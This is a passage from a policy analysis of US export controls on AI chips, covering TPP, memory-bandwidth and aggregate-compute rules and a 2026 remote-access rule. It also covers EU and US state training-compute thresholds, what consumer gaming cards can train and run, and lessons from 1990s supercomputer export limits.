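For gaming cards at or above 4,800, the Bureau created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. A company that wants to ship an RTX 4090 to China applies at least 25 days ahead. CSET describes this as an expedited license, though in 2023 nobody outside the government knew what standard officials would apply. Under the 2023 rules, a company could ship the same card to a Vietnamese subsidiary of the Chinese company Baidu without a license, but officials would probably have refused to let an H100 go to a Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba, another Chinese company.

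The lighter treatment of gaming cards is easier to justify for training large models than for running finished ones. The RTX 5090 has more TPP than the A100 and similar memory bandwidth, but it has 32 GB of memory, against as much as 80 GB on the A100, and no fast links to other cards. Training a large model across thousands of RTX 5090s would therefore be slow and awkward. If a finished model fits in 32 GB, however, each card can run it alone, so the lack of fast links hardly matters.

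### Server processors near the line

The marketing test protects gaming cards from a limit meant for AI chips, but it doesn't protect CPUs sold for servers. A later CSET study of more than 900 AI chip products, including CPUs, found that some CPUs had already crossed a threshold that officials probably never meant to apply to them. Three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy processor appeared to need a full license for China, as did Tesla's D1 chip. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to need an expedited license.

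The Xeons reached that level because Intel added matrix units to their cores so that customers could run AI models without buying a separate AI chip. CSET used the usual peak formula for most of the CPUs in its data and multiplied the result by the bit length.

Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, each with a matrix unit that can do 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. With every core at its boost rate of 2.9 GHz, the chip does 380 trillion operations a second and has a TPP of about 3,040. Its two pieces of silicon cover about 1,526 mm², so the density is 2.0, and the chip needs an expedited license. At its base rate of 1.9 GHz, the TPP falls to about 1,990 and the density to 1.3, and it needs no license.

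CSET used the boost clock rate for all cores where Intel published one, and the base clock rate otherwise. This is reasonable because the rule requires the highest rate theoretically possible, but the Bureau had not said which clock rate to use for a CPU. CPUs seldom come with an official figure for trillions of operations per second, as AI chips do. CSET's count of 13 Xeons may therefore depend partly on its choice of clock rate.

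Home computers score far below the thresholds. The Ryzen 9 9950X has no such matrix units and scores about 140, less than a tenth of the lowest threshold.

CSET doesn't settle whether the Bureau should exempt CPUs. An exemption would give China more chips for running AI models and free some of its AI chips for training. Keeping the control might achieve little, because Intel could disable the matrix units in a version for China, as it had disabled a vector feature in some 2021 processors. The control could also push Chinese customers toward domestic processors and away from Intel, which earned 27 percent of its 2023 revenue in China. At a minimum, CSET recommends that the Bureau publish a method for calculating a CPU's score, which would help whether or not CPUs are exempted.

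### The memory limit of January 2026

The H20 had shown that the rules did not account for memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a memory bandwidth threshold while relaxing the controls. Since January 15, officials have reviewed applications to export certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s.

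| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The rule lists the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and its TPP limit is only 0.4 percent above the MI325X's score. Officials seem to have chosen the products first and then set the limits. The TPP limit alone would classify these three chips the same way, without the bandwidth limit. The bandwidth limit would matter for a B200 with half its arithmetic switched off, which would have a TPP of 18,000 but still have 8,000 GB/s of bandwidth, more than enough to generate text faster than the H200.

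The definition of memory bandwidth leaves few loopholes. It covers memory inside the chip's package and memory chips on the board around it, and exporters must include any memory traffic they don't report as link bandwidth. They must also report link bandwidth, memory capacity inside the package and peak power, but the rules set no limits on these.

A chip with a low enough score can get a license only if it has already been on sale in the United States, its export doesn't delay American orders, and the buyer isn't a military user. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment to confirm the specifications. This is much stricter than relying on a data sheet, which exporters of the Power Mac G4 could do.

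The rule also limits quantity. The total TPP of a product shipped to China can't exceed half the total TPP of that product shipped to US customers. If a company had delivered a million H200s to US customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China.

The policy still appears to be in force, but NVIDIA is no longer using it. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, and then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. The US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but China had restricted imports, and its limits are currently tighter than those of the US.

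### From single chips to totals

On November 16, 2026 the Bureau turned to computing that Chinese companies rent. It had ruled in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could therefore rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as bringing protections for remote access closer to those for physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the government's term for advanced AI here.)

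Under the new rule, suppliers need a license for covered chips that they know will go into a data centre providing "significant compute" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or 1.5 billion billion 8-bit operations a second.

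| Chip | TPP | Number needed for 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,790 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 2,271 |

The chips in the H100 row would draw about half a megawatt, and the RTX 5090s about one megawatt. The threshold is low compared with recent direct sales. AsiaOne reports that several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before. That is 13 times the threshold.

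Whether the rule's data-centre limit applies depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where the data centre is. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as covering data centres in embargoed countries, which is too narrow because the main targets are in places such as Malaysia. A separate part of the rule requires licences for chip exports to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exports to companies based in the United States don't need a licence, but the suppliers must file reports. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, systems that recommend products or posts are exempt from the data-centre limit.

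ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect immediately, but Morrison Foerster gives the effective date as November 19, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register. Data centres that already served such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after publication, to get a license.

Export law has used measures of total computing power before. CTP and APP both rated whole computers, and the 2022 rules defined a supercomputer partly by its computing power within 41,600 cubic feet. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped most countries at 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. The government never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally repeals most of it.

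A chip maker can calculate a chip's TPP and density before selling it, and the results stay the same wherever the chip goes. Aggregate TPP can't be calculated from the chip's specifications alone, because it depends on who rents the chips, who owns that customer and how many other chips the customer can use. It can therefore change after the sale. If a data centre in Singapore bought 1,000 H100s for local customers and later rented them all to a Chinese company, the change could require a license.

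A total also reduces the advantage of using many slower chips, though only chips that are already covered need the license. The RTX 5090 should count toward the total because gaming cards above 4,800 are controlled, with an exception. The RTX 4090D should not count because it is below that threshold.

### What industry is likely to contest

The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so most formal objections are still to come. Industry and allied governments protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, and lawyers are already telling clients what to challenge in its successor. The law firm Morrison Foerster points to the threshold and the way operators must add up their sites, and it calls the Bureau's statements about the legality of past rentals contestable.

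Adding up chips across sites looks like a problem. The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Many cloud companies run their sites this way for reliability. Eight linked sites that each rented 100 H100s to Chinese customers would together exceed the limit. But links good enough to balance web traffic may be far too slow for training one model across all eight sites. Since the stated concern behind the rule is training, it would be better to test whether the chips could work together on one job, though this would be harder to check.

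Operators also need to know whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. Morrison Foerster's summary describes it as covering computing for "companies", while *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes it as covering computing for "an entity". Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit if their use is combined, but each would be far below it if they are counted separately.

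Aggregate TPP is open to challenge as a unit because, like TPP, it leaves out memory and links. By Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, the 200 GB300s that reach the threshold could run six to seven times as many AI agents as the 758 H100s, so a customer with new chips gets much more useful work within the same allowance.

TPP is also a rate, so it doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips. Someone who rents 700 H100s for a year stays under the limit, while someone who rents 1,400 for a month exceeds it, even though the first customer gets six times as much computing.

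## What does better consumer hardware do to limits on AI training compute?

A better gaming card does little to help its owner reach the training compute thresholds in AI law. One RTX 5090 would need about 38 years to do 10²³ operations, which the EU treats as a sign of a general-purpose AI model, and about 3,800 years to do 10²⁵, the EU's threshold for models that may pose "systemic risk". But cheaper computing lets more companies exceed these thresholds, and better training methods let developers build equally capable models while staying below them. An RTX 5090 can also run models about as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier, because someone else has already trained them.

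### The thresholds in force

These laws count the total FLOP used to train a model, not the speed of the machines. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an A100 running at 312 trillion FLOP/s for a week, which does 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Two A100s would do the same in half a week. A company therefore can't get under the limit by using fewer chips for longer, though it can get under the aggregate TPP limit on rented computing that way.

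| Training compute | Where | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| 10²⁵ | EU | Also notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| 10²⁶ | California, New York, Illinois | Published safety protocols and reports of critical safety incidents, with heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |

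The 10²³ figure comes from guidelines that aren't legally binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it applies to models that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and it matches the compute developers typically use to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset. The rules can also cover models below the figure and exclude models above it that lack "significant generality". The draft guidelines used 10²², according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

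The AI Act itself sets the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission presumes that a model above it matches the most advanced models, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models or poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

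California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to KPMG. New York lawmakers rewrote their law in March to follow California's closely (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). Illinois's law, enacted in July but not yet in force, uses the same 10²⁶ figure and adds yearly outside audits for the largest developers (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

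President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered computing clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A cluster of that size running at 40 percent of its peak would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the federal government now has no such threshold.

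### How developers count the operations

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, describe two methods. The first uses the model's size and its training data:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing any token takes two of the six operations, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes the other four. For "mixtures of experts", the count includes only the parameters active for each token.

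This formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. A detailed calculation that accounts for the length of its training texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7 percent more. The Commission's billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10²³.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved

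The share is usually between 20 and 60 percent for language models. The two methods' results can differ by a factor of two, which matters to a developer close to the limit. The difference matters less for tracking the industry, because the compute used for the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year and so doubles in about half a year.

### What gaming cards could train

The RTX 5090 is rated at 419 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic when it also keeps running totals in 16 bits. Developers usually keep those totals in 32 bits during training so that small errors don't build up, which halves this card's rate to about 210 trillion. At 40 percent of that rate, the card does 84 trillion useful operations a second, or 2.65 × 10²¹ a year.

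The table gives the time needed to reach each threshold, with H100s for comparison. All times assume 40 percent of peak 16-bit performance and don't account for the network.

| Training compute | One RTX 5090 | 1,000 RTX 5090s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 38 years | 14 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | 3,800 years | 3.8 years | 10 months |
| 10²⁶ | 38,000 years | 38 years | 8 years |

Four RTX 5090s could perform 10²² operations, the EU's draft figure, in just under a year, so a hobbyist could have reached it. Reaching 10²³ on the same hardware would take more than nine years.

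If the speed of the best gaming card keeps doubling every 2.2 years, a single card will be able to do 10²³ operations in a year by about 2036, and 10²⁵ by about 2051.

The thousand-card figures are too optimistic because the cards have to keep exchanging results. Suppose each card holds a copy of a billion-parameter model and processes 4,000 tokens per step, which takes 0.29 seconds. Each card then has to send and receive about 4 GB, at 2 bytes per parameter, to combine its adjustments to the parameters with those from the other cards. Over 10-gigabit office networking, this exchange adds 3.2 seconds per step, so the 14-day run takes five and a half months. If the cards were in a thousand homes, each uploading at 100 megabits a second, the run would take about 42 years, longer than one card would need alone.

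Larger batches reduce this penalty, and so do training methods that exchange results only every few hundred steps. Memory is a harder problem for bigger models. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a single copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs 6.5 TB, or about 200 RTX 5090s. Gaming cards lack the fast links needed to split a model across them in this way.

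Gaming cards aren't a cheap alternative to a data centre either. A thousand of them cost $6.6 million at the November price of $6,599 each, and running them at full power for 3.8 years would add about $3 million in electricity. Renting H100s for the same 10²⁵ operations would cost roughly $13 million at $1.80 per chip-hour, and a company could finish in months by renting more chips.

### Cheaper hardware and the number of developers

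Cheaper hardware doesn't change how many operations it takes to train a model with a given ability. Heim and Koessler conclude that it lets more developers afford to reach a given compute threshold but doesn't change the risk from a model at that threshold. They suspect that the AI Act reflects a misunderstanding when it lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons to adjust its thresholds.

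They estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, counting only the computing for the final training run. These estimates look low because, at their rental price of $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic, each H100 would have to sustain about 72 percent of its 16-bit peak. At 40 percent, the costs would be nearly $13 million and $130 million.

How fast training costs fall matters more than their exact level. Heim and Koessler use a figure for machine-learning chips in which computing per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost of a given amount of computing falls tenfold in seven years, so a company that can just afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP today could then afford one of 10²⁶. Under a fixed threshold, more developers would have to comply, many of them small, and regulators would have more models to check. Heim and Koessler accept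 this as a possible reason to raise a threshold, but point out that society would then be accepting more risk.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put hardware and algorithms into one formula:

performance = A(H(money))

H is the number of FLOP a given sum of money buys, and A is how well a model performs for a given number of FLOP. Cheaper chips improve H, and better training methods improve A. The legal thresholds are set in FLOP, so cheaper chips change who can afford to reach them. Better training methods instead change what a model trained with that much compute can do.

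Progress in either hardware or algorithms has two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that any given budget buys a better model. This also helps the biggest spenders, who keep their lead unless performance hits a ceiling, as it did for reading handwritten digits. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the largest investors' models and spread later.

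This supports using a high threshold to find new dangers, but it offers less reassurance about later, when other developers can reproduce the same abilities with less computing.

### Better algorithms weaken a fixed number

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates that new training techniques and better data cut the cost of developing a model by a factor of three each year. An earlier estimate for image classification was similar, with the compute needed for a given accuracy halving every nine months, or falling by a factor of 2.5 a year, between 2012 and 2022.

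If the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that first takes 10²⁵ operations will take 10²³ about four years later. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the same drop would take a little over two and a half years.

Suppose a large lab trains a model with 10²⁶ operations for $100 million, and a small company has $1 million. Each year, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance to a third, and computing per dollar grows 1.35-fold, so the cost of that performance falls about fourfold. The small company can match the lab's original model after 3.3 years, using about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the American threshold and the EU's 10²⁵. If only hardware improved, the company would need 15 years to afford the model and would use the full 10²⁶ operations.

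If only hardware improves, it would take 26 years from the RTX 5090's launch until one gaming card could do 10²⁵ operations in a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, it would take just under six years until a year's training on one card could match the performance of a model trained with 10²⁵ operations. This is an extrapolation, and it assumes that the model would fit in the card's memory and that the new methods would work as well at small scale. Erben and colleagues note that testing algorithmic progress on the largest models is too expensive for outsiders, so even the current rate of progress is uncertain.

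Growth in spending has the opposite effect on a fixed threshold, because it brings more models over it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to changing the figure. Forecasts of the number are very rough, with Erben and colleagues' projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranging from 25 to 2,007 models. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models and still miss capable ones trained with less compute.

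### Last year's best models on one gaming card

A developer can also publish a trained model's weights, which lets other people run the model without paying to train it. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared such "open-weight" models with the best models of any kind. It included only open-weight models that would fit on one top gaming card when stored at 4 bits per parameter, with room for 8,000 tokens of context. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090.

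The researchers fitted a trend line to each group's scores and measured the average gap in time:

| Measure | What it tests | Lag of one-card models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | Users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 months |

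The four results aren't independent, because the Intelligence Index included the two tests below it. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The LMArena result is consistent with this, since users ask their own questions, but the one-card models were also catching up on that measure.

Some of the study's assumptions favor the gaming card. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can produce 20,000 tokens at a time. The KV cache would then need about 15 GB instead of under 7, leaving room on an RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion parameters. The scores also came from developers and outside testers, who probably ran many of the models at higher precision than 4 bits. But an owner who accepts slower output could run a larger model partly from main memory.

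A 2026 comparison suggests that the lag between the best models and those that run on consumer hardware hasn't grown much. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Qwen3.5 27B, an Alibaba model small enough for an RTX 5090, scored 42 on Artificial Analysis' index, the same as the medium setting of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. GPT-5 scored higher when it had longer to work, so the lag behind the best model of August 2025 was probably more than eight months. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months for open-weight models of any size, but most of the largest don't fit on a gaming card.

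Models that fit on one card can easily be trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. By the formula above, a 40-billion-parameter model exceeds that amount only after 42 trillion training tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of April 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens, so the 32-billion-parameter version used roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations. That version scored 66.8 percent on GPQA-Diamond. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31 percent, although outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute above 10²⁵ operations.

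An RTX 5090 would have needed about 2,700 years to train that Qwen3 model, but it can run the model at up to 112 tokens a second. Someone who only runs a model at home has none of the duties in the table of thresholds. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples, rarely adds any. Under the EU guidelines, a person who modifies a model becomes responsible as a provider only after using more than a third of the model's original training compute. For this Qwen3 model, that would take one RTX 5090 about 900 years.

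### Hooker's objections and the replies

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, published a detailed criticism of compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that compute is an unreliable guide to a model's ability and is becoming less reliable, since small models often outperform larger ones. She also argued that nobody had given a clear scientific reason for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and that the rules didn't explain how to count operations in newer kinds of model. In her view, the rules also ignored data quality and better training methods, and a fixed figure would soon be out of date.

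Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because it predicts how well a model predicts text, which roughly predicts its abilities, which roughly predict the risk. They argue that a threshold should only be a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine which safety measures to require.

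Training compute works well as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will usually get a worse model. Ability tests come too late to serve as a first filter, and a developer can deliberately make a model do badly on them.

The first-filter argument works better for the EU than for the American states. EU law lets developers contest the presumption and lets the Commission designate smaller models. The state laws make 10²⁶ part of the definition of a "frontier model", so they don't cover a dangerous model trained with less compute. But they mostly require developers to publish and report information, which is roughly what Heim and Koessler think a crude measure can justify.

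Erben and colleagues also answer each of Hooker's objections, though Heim is an author of both papers, so this isn't an independent opinion. They suggest using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which makes the exact figure less arbitrary, and letting the Commission use its power to designate capable smaller models. They recommend a threshold of 10²⁶. They also propose that developers report both the hardware estimate and the parameter estimate, so that regulators can compare them.

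These replies answer the complaint about measurement well, but they only partly address the problem of small models. The Commission has to notice a dangerous small model before designating it, and by then the model's weights may be on thousands of home computers. Hooker's case against using compute to measure danger is sound, and Qwen3's result compared with GPT-4's is a good example, but she doesn't show that another measure would work better before training begins.

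### Computing spent while a model runs

Part of Qwen3's advantage over GPT-4 came from reasoning before it answered, which uses computing after training that the thresholds don't count. At two operations per parameter per token, a 32-billion-parameter model does about 3 × 10¹³ operations to write a 500-token answer and 1.3 × 10¹⁵ to write 20,000 tokens. Using more tokens may produce a much better answer to a hard problem, but it doesn't change the model's training compute.

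An RTX 5090 could write the 20,000 tokens in about three minutes. It could also make six shorter attempts at once, and the owner could keep the best one. A faster card with more memory would allow more attempts, so the same downloaded model could solve harder problems at home without any new training.

Erben and colleagues leave this computing out of the count because users choose how much of it to use. That is reasonable for a threshold that developers have to apply in advance, but it makes the count a weaker guide to what a model can do. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. For the Qwen3 model, which was trained with 7 × 10²⁴ operations, that would be equivalent to between 3.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The whole range is above the EU threshold, and the top of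 it is above the American one.

It is also becoming harder to separate training a model from running it. To train a reasoning model, developers have it attempt many problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Each attempt involves running the model in the ordinary way, but it is also part of the training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent. DeepSeek then spent around 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run. Erben and colleagues now recommend counting all computing that directly contributes to changing the final model's parameters.

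The computing used to generate training data with other models is harder to count. The AI Act's explanatory text includes it, but a developer might generate 100 answers and keep only one. It is unclear whether the other 99 should count, or how to divide the total if several models later use the same data. If the data came from another company's model, the developer may not know how much computing it took. A small model can learn a lot from a large model's answers, so leaving out the computing used to generate them understates how much went into training the small model.

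## How can a performance threshold be set so that it does not go out of date?

No performance limit stays up to date by itself, but a regulator can estimate how long one will last. The estimate depends heavily on which trend and measure the regulator picks. For example, gaming cards could match the H100's TPP as early as 2027 or as late as 2033. The clearest method for choosing a limit dates from 1995, and it also shows when no limit can work.

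### The floor and the ceiling

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), which advised the US government on its export limit for fast computers, argued that a workable limit must lie between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the performance of the fastest computers that are too common to control, or that countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. The ceiling is the minimum performance needed for a military use of concern. Nobody can enforce a limit below the floor, and a limit above the ceiling allows exports of computers powerful enough for that use. Once the floor has risen above the ceiling for every such use, no limit can be effective.

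To find the floor, they looked at how small, cheap and easy to upgrade each computer was, how many the maker had sold, and through how many dealers. They assumed that a new model takes up to two years to spread widely. To find the ceiling, they asked the people who ran military programs for the smallest computer that would do each job. The answer often depended on how soon the result was needed. For example, a codebreaker who needs a key within 24 hours gets little from a computer that takes a month to find it.

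| Estimate made in mid-1995 | MTOPS |
|---|---|
| Fastest uncontrollable computers, 1995 | 4,000–5,000 |
| Fastest uncontrollable computers, late 1996 or 1997 | about 7,500 |
| Fastest uncontrollable computers, before 2000 | over 16,000 |
| Military research and development uses | a group starting at about 7,000 |
| Military operations, such as weather forecasting and defense against cruise missiles | a group starting at about 10,000 |

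That left room for a limit between about 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, but the study's forecast implied that this range would disappear within about two years. After that, a limit could protect only the more demanding uses. Goodman and colleagues therefore recommended a review at least every 12 months. They wrote that governments had previously tended to put off reviews until industry complained loudly enough.

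### What the government did with the figures

The January 1996 limits for civilian buyers followed the study closely. They were 7,000 MTOPS for countries such as China and Russia, and 10,000 for countries that worried officials less. But the limit for military buyers in China and Russia was 2,000, no more than half the study's floor. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) reports that officials could neither explain nor document how they had chosen the military limit. The Power Mac G4 exceeded it in 1999. By the study's reasoning, computers that fast were already uncontrollable in 1995, so the G4 problem was foreseeable.

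GAO also criticized the study for giving no evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable and no estimate of what controlling them would cost. The number of machines that would be hard to track was anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The study was also supposed to assess what countries of concern could do with fast computers, but it covered only American uses. Its lead author replied that the government had not collected the data.

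These gaps are serious, but GAO's own evidence doesn't settle the matter either. GAO found that countries such as China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions. This evidence is about who made the computers, and it doesn't show whether anyone could keep track of thousands of them once dealers had sold them.

In 1998 the Department of Energy concluded that India and Pakistan could make good use of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS in their nuclear weapons programs. This was a greater problem for the method, because those computers were below the floor and no limit on computers could have prevented these uses for long.

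In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer applied the method again and found that controls were still viable but much weaker. It had become hard to name an extremely important use that a country of concern would probably pursue and that a controllable limit would seriously delay.

When the Bureau of Export Administration announced this second study, it said the first had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. The first study actually forecast about 7,500 MTOPS, so the Bureau's check against 2,000 MTOPS is little evidence of whether the forecast came true.

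### How clusters strained the method

In August 2000 the government raised the limit for China and Russia to 28,000 MTOPS, just above the 26,000 it expected from an eight-processor computer due early the next year. But people had already used parts that anyone could buy to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). The fastest mass-market processor was then rated at 3,000 to 4,000, so about 20 of them would have a combined rating of 70,000.

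The 1995 study had barely considered clusters, which undermine the method because they have no natural maximum size. With clusters, the floor depends on how many machines a buyer can afford and connect, not on the fastest product on sale. A floor of 70,000 was far above what the Stanford researchers thought was needed to simulate a nuclear blast.

But clusters were less useful than their ratings implied. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software, the operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. The real floor was therefore below 70,000, but GAO could not determine how far.

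Upgrades cause a similar problem. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) recounts a 1993 complaint by an industry association that buyers could turn workstations into supercomputers like "a Lego set" by swapping in a board with faster processors. One proposed remedy was to rate a computer as if every processor slot were full. That would account for the empty slots in a four-slot machine sold with one chip, but not for a buyer later installing faster chips or connecting several machines.

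### How long a limit lasts

Suppose the best consumer machine has performance P today and doubles in performance every d years. After t years it reaches P × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to the limit L gives the limit's lifetime:

t = d × log₂(L / P)

If the threshold were set at the H100's TPP of 15,832, it would be 2.36 times the 6,704 of today's best consumer card, the RTX 5090. Consumer cards would need 1.24 doublings to reach it. That would take 3.1 years if TPP doubled every 2.5 years, the commonly quoted figure for graphics card performance per dollar. But TPP rose by only 27 percent in the 2.3 years between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090. At that pace, a doubling would take 6.7 years, and consumer cards would reach the threshold in 8.3 years.

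The table adds a longer trend and a second measure, the H100's memory bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s. Counting starts from the RTX 5090's launch in January 2025.

| Measure | Trend | Doubling time | Lifetime | Gaming cards reach the H100 in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 8800 GTX to RTX 5090 | 2.0 years | 2.4 years | mid-2027 |
| TPP | Performance per dollar, 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | 3.1 years | early 2028 |
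| TPP | RTX 4090 to RTX 5090 | 6.7 years | 8.3 years | mid-2033 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8800 GTX to RTX 5090 | 4.2 years | 3.8 years | late 2028 |
| Memory bandwidth | RTX 4090 to RTX 5090 | 2.8 years | 2.5 years | mid-2027 |

A limit on TPP expires before a limit on bandwidth if the long trend continues, but lasts more than three times as long if the recent trend does. Neither trend is clearly right, because the long one includes the one-time gain from adding tensor cores and the recent one is based on two cards made with the same manufacturing process.

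A regulator who wants a limit to last five years has to set it at 4 times the performance of today's best machine if performance doubles every 2.5 years, but at only 1.7 times if it doubles every 6.7 years. If the regulator chooses the lower figure and performance grows faster than expected, the limit will affect ordinary buyers before the five years are up, but the higher figure leaves everything up to that level uncontrolled from the first day.

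The formula also assumes smooth growth. In mid-1999 a fast Pentium III was rated at about 1,300 MTOPS, and desktop processors were doubling in speed about every 20 months. At that rate, they would have reached the 2,000 MTOPS limit in about a year. The G4 passed it within months because its vector unit more than tripled the chip's rating.

A threshold that lasts a long time isn't necessarily a good one. The 70 WT limit on Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is about 106 times the score of the Ryzen 9 9950X, so if scores double every 2.4 years, the limit would last about 16 years. It lasts this long because APP counts only 64-bit arithmetic. A limit on AI hardware could last just as long because it measured the wrong kind of performance.

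So far the dangerous use has stayed fixed, but Goodman and colleagues pointed out that a given problem needs less computing as algorithms improve. The ceiling then falls while the floor rises. If the floor doubles every d years and the ceiling halves every h years, they meet after

t = log₂(ceiling / floor) ÷ (1/d + 1/h)

Suppose a use needs 1,000 times as much computing as hardware too common to control can provide. If hardware performance doubles every 2.5 years and algorithms don't change, common hardware will be sufficient in 25 years. If the computing required also falls by two-thirds each year, as recent estimates for AI training suggest, it will be sufficient in five. For AI, better algorithms can therefore make a threshold out of date much faster than better gaming cards do.

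### Comparing the designs

| Design | Real or proposed example | Ease of checking | Fit to the risk | Resistance to designing around it | Burden on ordinary buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
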